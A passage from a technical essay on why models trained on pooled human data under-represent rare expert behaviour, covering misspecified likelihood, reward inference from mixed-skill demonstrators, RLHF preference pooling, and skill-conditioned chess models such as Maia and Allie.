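The main theorem assumes *realizability*, meaning that some model in the class matches the data distribution exactly. If none does, the class is *misspecified*, and training can discard rare expert behaviour even with unlimited data, particularly if that behaviour depends on a distinction the model cannot make.

Suppose that 99% of the records come from a common situation in which everyone takes a routine action. The other 1% come from a rare situation that only experts handle, and there they always deviate from the routine. A model that could tell the situations apart would predict every decision perfectly. If the model's inputs omit the detail that distinguishes them, or the model is too simple to use that detail, it has to give the same probabilities in both situations, and the best it can do is give the deviation a probability of 1%.

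The model's overall rate of deviation matches the data exactly, but 99% of its deviations occur in the common situation, where no expert would deviate. In the rare situation, it takes the expert action only 1% of the time. If typical people also handled the rare situation and experts made only 5% of the decisions there, the model would give the deviation a probability of 0.05% in every situation. More records of the same kind would only make these figures more precise.

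The econometrician Halbert White showed in 1982 that, under fairly broad conditions, a maximum-likelihood fit to a class of models that does not contain the true distribution converges to the model in the class with the smallest KL divergence from that distribution. This divergence is an average over situations, weighted by how often each occurs. In the 99-to-1 example, learning to recognise the rare situation would lower the average loss by 0.056, so a model with limited capacity may lower its loss more by improving slightly on common cases.

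An appendix to *The Coverage Principle* gives a case in which this preference ruins coverage. A version with round numbers has two candidate models and two situations, one with 99% of the records and one with 1%. In both situations, people split evenly between two actions. The first model matches this split in the rare situation but gives one action a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.5 in the common one. The second matches it in the common situation but gives one action a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.5 in the rare one. Their excess losses are 0.020 and 0.016, so with enough data maximum likelihood selects the second model, despite its fiftyfold error in the rare situation.

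Convex model classes give better protection. Roughly, a class is convex if blending the parameters of two models never yields lower probabilities than blending their predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that, for such a class, the fitted model covers the data almost as well as the KL-closest model does, even when no model in the class has a low divergence. But this is little help if the KL-closest model itself gives the experts' behaviour little probability, and neural networks are not convex in this sense.

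### Model size and rare knowledge

Capacity limits of this kind show up in language models. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed short biographies of invented people into ordinary web text and varied the biographies' share of the data. They trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and tested whether each could complete facts such as a person's birthplace.

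A model with 70 million parameters memorised almost none of the biographies when they made up 25% or less of its training data, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. At 20%, accuracy was still near zero after the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times. When the percentage was held fixed, increasing the model's size produced a similarly sudden change, from memorising almost no biographies to memorising most of them.

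Gu and colleagues explain this as a knapsack problem. To minimise loss, a model must use its limited capacity where it reduces the loss most. Memorising a biography reduces the loss in proportion to how often that biography appears, so a small model does better to use all its capacity on web text. As models grow, extra capacity helps less with web text, until memorising biographies reduces the loss more. Consistent with this, models memorised more people when the researchers removed some biographies at random, so that the rest appeared more often.

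Gu and colleagues found the same kind of threshold when the minority data taught models a short formula, for the slope between two points, rather than arbitrary facts. This suggests that a small model could also fail to learn a compact expert rule. However, the thresholds of 20% to 40% apply to particular tasks and model sizes, and do not imply that a large model would fail to learn from a 5% minority.

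Among existing language models, size and frequency both help. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, some with millions of publications and some with fewer than 50. An automated system checked whether the references were real. For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the following formula explained 60% of the variation in quality:

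quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ).

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The other letters are fitted constants. In the middle of the curve, a tenfold increase in model size raised quality by about 0.22 in the Llama family, while a tenfold increase in publications raised it by about 0.08 across families. Very roughly, a tenfold larger model could make up for a topic being several hundred times rarer. The number of publications is only a proxy for how often any particular reference appeared in training.

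The curve may also explain why other accounts seem to disagree about which knowledge gains from scale. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that improvements tend to concentrate on frequent facts. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, found the reverse in small models trained on the same Wikipedia text. Between Llama-type models of 208 and 360 million parameters, accuracy on facts that appeared fewer than 1,024 times rose from 29.1% to 32.7%, while accuracy on more frequent facts fell from 88.7% to 85.4%. Three other architectures also improved on the rarer facts, with mixed results on the frequent ones. On an S-shaped curve, facts near the top have little left to gain and facts near the bottom gain little until the model is much larger, so the facts in between gain most.

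Adding ordinary data does not always harm a model's rare knowledge. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) compared models of the same size trained on 10 million and 100 million words. When rare words occurred equally often in both datasets, the models trained on the larger one learned them better on average, even though the words made up only a tenth as large a share of its text. The additional text probably taught the models more about grammar and context, which helped them interpret the rare words. Ordinary players' chess games could likewise teach a model the rules and common patterns it needs to make sense of an expert's move.

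Most of this evidence concerns facts with one correct answer, whereas experts and typical people give competing answers to the same question. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises the closest parallel, a finding called "knowledge overshadowing", in which well-known facts can suppress a model's recall of related but less popular ones.

### When correct demonstrations are not enough

Maximum likelihood can fail even when every demonstration is correct. Joshi and colleagues prove this for questions with several correct answers. Their argument depends on what the developer can assume in advance.

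Maximum likelihood works well under a *policy-class assumption*, which is that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known, limited set Π. With m demonstrations from an optimal demonstrator, the fitted policy's value is at most 6 log(2|Π|/δ)/m below the demonstrator's, with probability at least 1 − δ. For a thousand candidate policies and a thousand demonstrations, the shortfall is at most 0.064 with probability at least 95%.

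A *reward-class assumption* instead limits the possible standards of correctness. The true reward function belongs to a known set R, but the demonstrator may choose among correct answers in any way. Joshi and colleagues argue that this is more realistic, because describing what makes a mathematical solution correct is easier than describing how particular students write their solutions. They also prove that it is the weaker assumption when the demonstrator is optimal.

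Their first counterexample has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and two possible rewards. Under the first reward only 0 is correct, and under the second both answers are. The first reward is the true one, so every demonstration shows 0. Suppose the developer maximises likelihood over all policies that would always be correct under one reward or the other. The fitted policy answers 0 on questions in the training data, but its answers to new questions don't affect the likelihood, so a policy that always answers 1 on those fits equally well. With 1,000 demonstrations and 100,000 equally likely questions, such a policy is right at most 1% of the time. The theorem shows only that *some* best-fitting policy fails this badly. A real network might well generalise correctly, but not because of maximum likelihood alone.

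The developer could respond by allowing only one policy per reward, which chooses uniformly among the answers that reward counts as correct, but this fails more decisively. Suppose there is one question and two candidate rewards. The false reward counts 100 answers as correct, the true reward counts 101, and only one answer is on both lists. The demonstrator always gives that shared answer. The policy for the false reward gives it probability 1/100 and the policy for the true reward gives it 1/101, so maximum likelihood selects the policy for the false reward. That policy is correct 1% of the time, and more data only increases its likelihood advantage. The model is again misspecified, because the demonstrator does not choose uniformly.

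Joshi and colleagues offer a learner that avoids both failures by working with the rewards directly. When every demonstration is correct, it goes through them once, as follows:

1. Give every candidate reward a weight of 1.
2. For each question, choose the answer with the largest total weight of rewards that count it as correct.
3. Look at the demonstrator's answer, and set to zero the weight of every reward that counts it as wrong.
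4. Among the remaining rewards, double the weight of each one that counts the learner's own answer as wrong.

The learner never finds out whether its answers were correct, but the total weight still cannot grow. The doubling adds the weight of rewards that accept the demonstrator's answer but not the learner's. Step 3 removes at least as much, because the learner chose the answer accepted by rewards with the most total weight. The true reward is never removed, and its weight doubles at every mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2^M, which cannot exceed the starting total |R|, so M is at most log₂|R|. With a million candidate rewards, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes. In both counterexamples it makes none, because it picks the answer that is correct under both rewards.

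For new questions drawn at random, a version of this learner has a shortfall of at most order log|R|/m when the demonstrator is optimal. Otherwise the bound is of order √(Δ log|R|/m) + log|R|/m, where Δ is the gap between the demonstrator's value and the best possible value. Joshi and colleagues also extend the method to several answers per question. The method's main drawback is that a direct implementation stores a weight for every candidate reward, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of parameters in the reward function.

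The learner also fails to recover the behaviour of outnumbered experts, because its guarantee is still only relative to the crowd's average and must hold under every reward in R. In the running example, suppose the developer cannot rule out any of three rewards, one accepting only A, one only B and one only C. To match the crowd under all three, the learner must choose A at least 67% of the time, B at least 9.15% and C at least 23.85%, give or take a small error. These minimums add up to 100%, so the learner has to reproduce the crowd's mixture, just as maximum likelihood does. It could do better only if the developer knew enough about the task to exclude the rewards that favour A and C.

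## Inferring goals or preferences from people of mixed skill

Joshi and colleagues' learner keeps many candidate rewards without ever choosing one, but it is more common to fit a single reward function to people's choices and then train a policy to maximise it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that researchers often prefer this to imitation when a system has to outperform humans or work in new environments. When the people vary in skill, however, the fitted reward tends to be higher for the choices they make more often. Maximising it can then remove a minority's choice that imitation would have kept.

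### One level of rationality for everybody

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Because people make mistakes, many methods assume that they are "noisily rational":

P(a | x) ∝ exp(β r(x, a)).

The number β measures how closely choices follow the reward. At β = 0 people choose at random, and when β is large they almost always take the best action.

Suppose a developer fits this model to the running example with one β for everybody. The most likely reward reproduces the pooled frequencies, so

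r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.670/0.0915)/β ≈ 1.99/β.

By the same calculation, the blunder, C, gets a reward 0.96/β higher than B. The best action, B, therefore gets the lowest reward of the three. A different β would change the size of these gaps but not the order of the actions.

The loss of B comes from maximising the fitted reward, since a policy that does so always plays A. A policy that sampled from the fitted model at the same β would instead reproduce the mixture and play B 9.15% of the time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes the general tendency of maximum likelihood to give higher reward to whatever demonstrators do often, even when that behaviour is not optimal.

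The method works much better when people's errors really are random. If B is worth 2, A is worth 1 and C is worth 0, and everyone is noisily rational, with β = 0.5 for typical people and β = 2 for experts, then typical people choose B 51% of the time and experts choose it 87% of the time. B is the most common action in the pooled data, so even a fit with a single β ranks it first. A policy that maximises the inferred values therefore chooses B every time, which is better than the experts do, even though they supplied only 5% of the records.

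### A separate level for each group

If the records show who made each decision, the developer can fit one reward and a separate β for each group. This helps with random error, because a group that chooses erratically gets a low β and has less influence on the reward, but typical people in the original example are not erratic.

With a positive β, a group's most frequent action must be the one with the highest reward. Typical people mostly choose A and experts mostly choose B, so no single reward can explain both groups with positive β. If β cannot be negative, the most likely fit matches typical people exactly and gives experts a β of zero, as if they had chosen at random. If β can be negative, experts get a negative one, as if they were trying to do badly. Reversing the signs of the reward and every β fits the choices equally well, but then typical people appear to be trying to do badly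 instead.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that learns a positive or negative weight for each annotator. Simulated annotators chose between pairs of action sequences. Reliable annotators noisily followed the true reward, and reversed ones followed its opposite. The method starts with a reward of zero and equal trust in everyone, so its first step is roughly a vote. It recovered the right reward in all 200 runs with three reliable annotators and one reversed, but never with one reliable annotator and three reversed.

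The same pattern held across 66 mixtures of ten annotators. The method succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones, and failed when the reliable annotators were outnumbered. Annotators who answered at random made little difference, except when the other two groups were nearly equal in number. A few experts can therefore outweigh many people who guess, but not a larger group that agrees on the wrong answer.

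Knowing each group's skill in advance does not fully solve the likelihood approach's problems. Kim and colleagues prove that setting each demonstrator's β from a declared skill level can leave an error that does not shrink, even when one demonstrator, or a blend of several, comes arbitrarily close to optimal.

Their alternative does not use a probability model. For each demonstrator, the developer specifies a limit ε on how far that person's average reward can fall below the best possible. The method keeps every reward function consistent with all of these limits. In the running example, suppose the rewards of the three actions are non-negative and add up to 1, as in Kim and colleagues' theory. Suppose also that the developer sets the limits at 0.15 for experts and 0.95 for typical people. If only A had value, experts would fall short by 0.90, so the method excludes that reward function.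 If only B had value, experts would fall short by 0.12 and typical people by 0.95, so the method keeps that one.

The 95% majority gets no extra influence here, because each limit counts once no matter how many records support it. But the limits have to be right, because declaring that typical people fall short by at most 0.5 would exclude the reward that values only B. Many rewards also remain, including some that value A and B equally, so the developer needs another rule for choosing among them.

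### Mistakes that look like preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann show why more data on behaviour cannot settle such questions. They describe a person as a reward function plus a "planner", the process that turns the reward into actions, including all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so a typical person who plays A may value A and choose well, or value B and choose badly.

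Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of behaviour does not identify what a person wants, because the simplest explanations include absurd ones, such as a person who wants nothing and acts by fixed rules, or one who wants exactly what they did at every moment. For any reasonable explanation, there is also one of similar complexity with the opposite reward and the opposite planner. Choosing between these explanations requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which observation cannot supply.

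Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on inverse reinforcement learning with wrong models of people, describe a case of procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After she has waited six days, a model that allows only for random error assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. A model that also allows for a common bias towards immediate comfort never reaches that conclusion. Similar errors occur when people lack information. Someone who walks to a café without knowing it has closed may seem to enjoy walks, and people who have never heard of an option may seem to dislike it.

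A model can also predict behaviour well and still be wrong about a person's preferences. If someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100, a model in which they enjoy boring work predicts 99% of their days correctly.

Assumptions about the task can help a great deal. The fit to the running example could assign any reward to each action. If a chess program's developer instead allows only rewards that depend on the result of the game, most moves by players of any level will be evidence that the player wants to win. A program with enough search could then find B even though few people play it. This works because the developer already knew the players' goal, and the goal is harder to specify for medical advice or essays.

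### Pairwise comparisons

Developers of language models usually infer rewards from comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to these comparisons and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The standard fit uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, which is the noisy-rational model for two options with β set to 1:

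P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Suppose that experts prefer B to A in 95% of comparisons and everyone else does so in 30%. The second figure is higher than their own choices would suggest, on the assumption that people recognise a good action more often than they find one. The pooled rate is

0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.3325,

and the fitted reward gap is r(B) − r(A) = ln(0.3325/0.6675) = −0.697. Without the experts it would have been −0.847, so they have moved the reward slightly in their direction but have not changed its sign.

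The next stage depends heavily on that sign. Developers normally maximise the reward minus a penalty, λ KL(π ‖ π_ref), for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, which is usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The best policy under this objective is

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/λ).

If the reference policy is the imitation model from earlier, the odds of B to A start at 0.0915/0.670 = 0.137. With λ = 0.1, optimisation multiplies these odds by exp(−6.97), or about 0.00094, which reduces them to about 0.00013. B would then appear at most once in roughly 7,800 samples, compared with once in eleven under imitation. With λ = 1, the odds would fall only to 0.068, but a larger λ would also limit how much the model could improve where the reward is right.

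The pooled rate passes 50%, and the fitted reward begins to favour B, only once experts make 31% of the comparisons. Training directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, does not avoid the problem. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, treat direct preference optimisation, a popular method that does this, as equivalent to RLHF in their analysis.

### Whose preferences a pooled reward represents

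A reward fitted to many people's pooled comparisons may not match the preferences of any one of them. Gölz and colleagues call the person whose preferences it would match a "mythical user", and *PEBS* (2026) makes the same point about the average rater.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, identified how a reward model trained on people's comparisons ranks options. They assumed unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a model free to give each option any score. The model then ranks options by *Borda count*, the average probability that people prefer an option to another one. This holds whenever the model's inputs leave out something that affects people's choices, whether that is who they are, what they value or how they err.

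The ranking of A and B can therefore depend on C. In the running example, A leads B by 33.5 percentage points in their direct comparisons. B would still get the higher Borda count if its win rate against C were more than 33.5 points above A's. This could happen if people mistook C, the blunder, for a good move when they saw it beside A but not when they saw it beside B.

A Borda count also gives little weight to how much a choice matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users come from wealthy families and would slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students, while a minority badly need the information. Including it gives higher average utility, but a reward fitted to the users' comparisons is higher for leaving it out. They prove that the ranking by fitted reward matches the ranking by average utility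 if individual deviations from the average follow the same well-behaved distribution for every option. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons.

Gölz and colleagues measure how much average utility a method can lose in the worst case. They define *distortion* as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the trained policy. If each user supplies one comparison, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least about β/2, where β again measures how closely people's choices follow their own utilities. RLHF does worse, with a worst-case distortion that is at least about β without a KL limit and can grow exponentially with β when there is one. Nash learning from human feedback, which seeks a policy that no permitted alternative beats more than half the time, keeps worst-case distortion to about β/2 with or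 without a KL limit. But this method would not help the experts when the only options are A and B, because A wins two thirds of the comparisons.

### The Sign Estimator

Further assumptions make it possible to recover average utility. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, first explain why the standard fit gets this average wrong. Suppose 70% of users value an option at +1, relative to an alternative worth 0, and 30% value it at −10. The average is −2.3, but the first group chooses the option 73% of the time and the second almost never, so the pooled rate is 51% and the standard fit ranks the option above the alternative. Making the minority's dislike a hundred times stronger would barely change the pooled rate, because the minority already almost never chooses the option.

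Aouad and colleagues show that the standard fit recovers a weighted average of users' utilities when utility is a linear function of an answer's features and the differences between paired answers follow a bell curve. Each user's weight is the average variance of their choices, p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first option. An expert who picks B 95% of the time has a variance of 0.0475, against 0.21 for a typical person who picks it 30% of the time. If those comparisons were representative, each expert's utilities would get less than a quarter of the weight of a typical person's. Aouad and colleagues note that the users who get less weight include those with "the most informed opinion".

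Aouad and colleagues replace log loss with zero-one loss on the comparisons. Minimizing log loss fits the reward function to the size of the majority on every pair, and when no reward function can match them all, the result is a compromise. The Sign Estimator instead selects the reward function that agrees with the most individual choices, so only the option it ranks higher in each pair matters. In practice, they use a smooth approximation of zero-one loss and sharpen it during training.

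The Sign Estimator assumes that people's utilities for each option are distributed symmetrically around their average. The majority then prefers whichever option has the higher average utility, and the estimator recovers the correct ranking with unlimited data. The standard fit can still fail under this assumption.

Aouad and colleagues tested the Sign Estimator on 200 simulated people. They gave GPT-4o-mini a summary of a real person's survey answers and recorded how likely it was to prefer each answer in 43,834 pairs. This gave them a utility function for every simulated person, from which they could calculate the true average. The angle between the fitted and true average utilities fell from 63.24 degrees with the standard method to 41.55 with the Sign Estimator, where 90 degrees would mean no relation. The share of pairs on which the fitted reward disagreed with the true average fell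 from 11.60% to 8.21%. When they exaggerated the differences between people twelvefold, disagreement fell from 18.21% to 11.2%. The Sign Estimator also did better than an algorithm that used people's identities to sort them into two, three or five groups.

These are sizeable gains in representing a population's average preference, but they do not show that the method protects experts. At a pooled rate of 33.25%, the Sign Estimator ranks A above B, as the majority does. Average utility also favours A if utilities come from the Bradley–Terry model, where the experts' gap in favour of B is 2.94 and everyone else's is −0.85, for a weighted average of −0.66. With 25% experts, the average would favour B, but the pooled rate would be only 46%, so both the Sign Estimator and the standard fit would still rank A higher. The symmetry assumption rules out cases like this, in which a small group has strong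 views on one side.

### Differences of taste and differences of skill

Whether a pooled reward is wrong depends on why people disagree. Liu and colleagues argue that the central statistical challenge is deciding what to estimate, which could be the average utility, a subgroup's utility, each person's utility or some robust combination.

If people disagree because they like different things, there is a good case for counting them equally. Aouad and colleagues cite a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi showing that, under certain conditions on rational choice and equal treatment, society's utility must be the sum of individual utilities. Preferring short answers is not a mistake, and a professional writer's preference for long ones does not deserve twenty times the weight. On this view, it is unfair to discount a minority with a great deal at stake, like the low-income students, or to favour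 a minority because of its credentials.

The argument changes if people want the same thing but disagree about how to get it. Patients choosing between two treatments mostly want to recover. We can count their wellbeing equally without giving equal weight to their guesses about the treatments, and most would probably want the choice to follow the better-informed opinion. In the running example, if B is better for everyone by their own standards, a reward that favours A benefits no one, even if it accurately reflects what people chose.

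Weighting people by skill has risks, however. Someone has to decide who the experts are, and the weighting would favour experts' tastes along with their knowledge. Strong views are poor evidence of skill, since a confident person may be wrong, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. A person may also be skilled in one area and not in another. Liu and colleagues criticise models that give each annotator one fixed β for this reason, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets β vary with context.

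Many comparisons involve both kinds of difference. One answer to a medical question may be more accurate and another more kindly phrased, and a developer cannot tell from a single click whether the rater chose for accuracy or tone. If raters were asked about the two separately, the developer could weight them by skill on accuracy and equally on tone.

A reward model can at least detect that people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one to predict a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Some raters in their dataset had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but the training data didn't label which was which. The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. In a second version of the model, ranking answers by the bottom 1% of their predicted scores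 cut the rate at which it ranked a harmful answer above a safe one from 32.1% to 13.4% on prompts designed to elicit harm.

A developer cannot tell from a wide spread whether annotators differ in taste, skill or the instructions they received. Ranking by the bottom 1% also gives any group larger than that something close to a veto, whether its objections are expert or mistaken. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), identifying the hidden types of annotator in a dataset requires rankings of three or more answers, because pairwise comparisons alone are not enough. Those rankings would still show only that one group favours B and another favours A. To learn which group is more skilled, a developer needs evidence beyond the preferences, such as how the recommended actions turned out.

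## Recording skill so that the model can separate experts from the rest

In a pooled dataset, the experts' policy gets mixed with everyone else's because the model's input does not show who made each decision. In *skill conditioning*, the developer adds that information, so ordinary training with log loss produces a separate policy for each level of skill, and a user can request the experts' policy. Even without an explicit label, other parts of the input may reveal skill, such as a person's earlier decisions, the subject they are writing about or how well their decisions turned out.

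### What a label changes

Suppose each record in the running example carries a label s, either "typical" or "expert". The model now predicts π(a | x, s), and log loss is lowest when

π(a | x, s) = πₛ(a | x),

which is the policy of the group named in the label. With the label set to "expert", the best action, B, gets a probability of 0.88 instead of 0.0915. The experts' 5% share no longer affects the policy that the model should learn for them. It only affects how many records the model can learn it from.

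Labels also increase the penalty for ignoring the experts. A model that treats everyone as typical has a loss 0.114 above the minimum achievable with labels, compared with only 0.015 above the minimum achievable without them. The gap is larger with labels because the model gives a probability of 0.05 to choices it could have predicted with 0.88. For a model with limited capacity, learning what the experts do can therefore reduce the loss by over seven times as much when labels are included.

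Labels also let a developer show the model more expert records without changing the correct policy for any skill level. Monroe and colleagues resampled their chess games so that all skill levels appeared equally often during training, which gave the model more training on the rare levels. If the games had been unlabelled, resampling would have changed the mixture of skill levels, and so the policy the model learned.

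Labelling mistakes do the most damage to small groups. Suppose every expert record is labelled correctly, but one in twenty typical records is wrongly labelled expert. Because typical people outnumber experts so heavily, they then supply nearly half of the records labelled expert. The probability of B under the expert label falls from 0.88 to 0.48, and that of A, the mediocre action, rises from 0.10 to 0.39.

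### Chess ratings as labels

Chess offers the clearest evidence on skill conditioning, since chess websites rate every player. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* introduced Maia, which avoids mixing skill levels by using nine models, each trained on 12 million games from one 100-point rating band, from 1100 to 1900. Every model was most accurate for players near its own level, usually one band higher. The 1100 model did best on players in the 1200 band, predicting 50.8% of their moves, and the 1900 model did best on its own band, predicting 52.9%.

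The 1100 and 1900 models chose the same move in 65% of positions, so play is often similar across this range. Limiting the search of Stockfish, a leading chess engine, did not have the same effect as training on weaker players. At every search limit the researchers tested, Stockfish matched strong players' moves more often than weak players'.

Rare experts may not supply enough data to train a separate model, and such a model could not learn the basics of the game from everyone else's records. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) instead used a single model with both players' ratings as inputs. Averaged over three skill groups, it correctly predicted 53.25% of moves, compared with 51.39% for the best of the nine separate Maia models, and it had about a quarter as many parameters as the nine combined. A version trained only on the games available to Maia still reached 52.74%, so most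 of the gain did not come from extra data.

A single model also gives more consistent predictions across skill levels. Nine independent models may predict that players will find a move at one level, miss it at the next and find it again at the one after. Tang and colleagues found that the probability of the correct move rose steadily with rating in 27% of positions for Maia-2, but in only 1% for the original Maia. Changing the player's own rating altered Maia-2's predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating altered it in at most 6%.

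Maia-2 sorts ratings into 11 categories, and the top one includes everyone above 2000, so it still mixes players of different skill levels. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* reports that about 10% of players on Lichess were above 2000, and *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) reports that 0.4% were above 2500. On these figures, only about one in twenty-five players in the top category is above 2500. A user who requests that category will get the policy of a strong club player, with a small contribution from grandmasters.

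*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* describes Allie, a model that represents ratings on a continuous scale rather than in categories. It learns one vector for a rating of 500 and another for 3000, and blends them for ratings in between, so a 1750 player gets half of each. Allie receives these vectors before the moves of the game. Monroe and colleagues use the same kind of blend in Maia-3, with end points of 0 and 5000. On a shared test set, Maia-3 predicted 57.1% of moves and Maia-2 52.0%. The models also differ in design and in how much of the game they take as input, so the way they represent ratings may explain little of this gap.

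A continuous scale lets a user request a rating of 4000, which no human has. The training data contain no moves by such a player, so nothing guarantees that the model will play better at 4000 than at 3000.

Allie's method comes from text generation, where a tag at the start of a document can indicate what kind of text follows. A developer could tag each document in a language model's training data with its source, and users could then request text like a medical journal's rather than a forum's. But source is a rougher guide to skill than a chess rating, because journals publish some bad papers and a leading expert may answer questions on a forum.

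### Inferring skill from earlier decisions

A model can do without labels if the records keep each person's decisions together and in order. The best prediction of the next decision is still a mixture, but the weight of each group now depends on the person's history h:

π(a | x, h) = Σᵢ P(i | h) πᵢ(a | x).

Suppose a person's choices are independent once we know their skill. Each choice then multiplies the odds that they are an expert by a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of that choice for an expert divided by its probability for a typical person. For B the ratio is 0.88/0.05 = 17.6. The odds start at 5 to 95, so one choice of B raises the probability that the person is an expert from 5% to 48%, and two raise it to 94%.

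| Earlier choices | Probability of "expert" | Next choice is A (mediocre) | Next choice is B (best) | Next choice is C (blunder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| B | 48% | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| B, B | 94% | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| A | 0.7% | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| B, C | 7% | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.23 |

After a single B, the model already assigns B a higher probability than A. A user who always takes the most probable action would then get the best one, even though experts supplied only 5% of the data. One blunder almost cancels the effect of that B.

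These figures depend heavily on the independence assumption. If typical people's choices of B all came from the one person in twenty who has memorised it and always plays it, a second B would slightly lower the probability of "expert", from 48% to 45%, instead of raising it to 94%. The model would still expect B the next time this situation arose, but it would have much less reason to expect expert decisions elsewhere. A flexible model trained on such sequences could learn this dependence from the data, but a developer who calculates skill by multiplying ratios would miss it.

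*Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) infers skill explicitly from a player's moves. Its system has a separate language model for each skill level. For each model, it adds up −log of the probability the model assigned to each move so far, then uses the model with the lowest total to predict the next move. This method ignores how common each skill level is. In the running example, it would classify anyone who played B once as an expert, although slightly more than half of the people who do so are typical.

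In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) tested whether a model learns to estimate players' skill when its training text contains no ratings. Karvonen trained small language models to predict the next character in the written moves of 16 million Lichess games, then used a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input, to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger model, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network of the same design.

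Inferring skill can also lead a model to play below its ability. The larger model scored 69.6% against Stockfish's weakest setting from the normal starting position, but only 16.7% when the game began with 20 random moves. The probe classified 99.4% of games with random openings as low-skill, which suggests that the model was predicting how weak players would continue. To test this, Karvonen subtracted the model's average activity in weak players' games from its average activity in strong players' games, and added the difference to its activity during play. The score after random openings rose to 43.2%, while the score from the normal position rose only to 72.3%.

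This adjustment recovered about half of the lost performance. Low inferred skill may not explain the rest, because random moves also lead to strange positions that the model may handle badly at any skill level. Still, the experiment suggests that a model trained on mixed data can play below its ability because the earlier moves look like those of weak players.

Earlier moves can be useful even when the model already has the player's rating. Tang and colleagues gave Maia-2 only the current position because they thought history had little effect. Monroe and colleagues found that including the seven previous positions substantially improved Maia-3's predictions, but extending this to 31 brought no significant further gain. The history may show what a player is planning as well as how good they are, so the improvement can't be attributed to skill inference alone.

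### Knowledge that a model has but does not use

A model that makes a weak decision may lack the knowledge to do better, or it may have that knowledge and not use it. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied this distinction in Maia-2 in *Playing Dumb*. They collected 1.15 million positions in which the model blundered at its lowest rating setting but chose the best move at some higher setting and at every setting above that.

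They first checked whether the model represented the position less accurately at the low setting. They defined 172 concepts that a computer can read off the board, such as whether a knight is pinned or a piece has more attackers than defenders. Linear probes detected these concepts with about 96% accuracy on average, and this hardly varied across the 11 rating settings. Probes trained at the highest setting were still about 93% accurate at the lowest.

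Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the model's output layer, which turns its internal activity into a choice of move and contains 8.2% of its parameters. They trained a separate layer for each of 71 concepts, using positions where the best move dealt with that concept and the low-rated choice did not. On new positions of the same kind, accuracy at ratings below 1200 rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It reached 80.0% even when the new layers were trained only on activity from the highest rating setting.

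The output layer can only recombine information that the rest of the network has already computed, so the information needed for a better move must have been present even at the low setting, where the model usually blundered. But each new layer worked only for its own concept. On positions involving other concepts, the retrained layers did worse on average than the original at all but the lowest ratings, so retraining did not make the model stronger overall.

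In a second experiment, the researchers amplified internal features associated with the relevant concept, without changing the model's parameters. Accuracy in the lowest band rose to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they amplified random features.

These results are good evidence that a model can make weak decisions and still have the knowledge to make better ones, but they do not show that training on mixed data preserves expertise in general. Jiao and colleagues selected positions that Maia-2 could already solve at a high setting, so the network had to contain the necessary knowledge, and any expert move it had not learned at any setting was left out. Maia-2 was also given ratings throughout training, and a model trained without them might not have learned the experts' moves as well.

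The concepts are also fairly simple, since they describe the current board rather than plans several moves ahead. When Tang and colleagues probed Maia-2 for harder judgements, its internal evaluation of the position agreed better with Stockfish's at higher rating settings. Its representation of simple facts, such as whether a player could capture the queen, did not vary in this way. A low rating setting may therefore make the model's evaluation of a position worse without affecting its representation of the board.

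### When the subject indicates the expert

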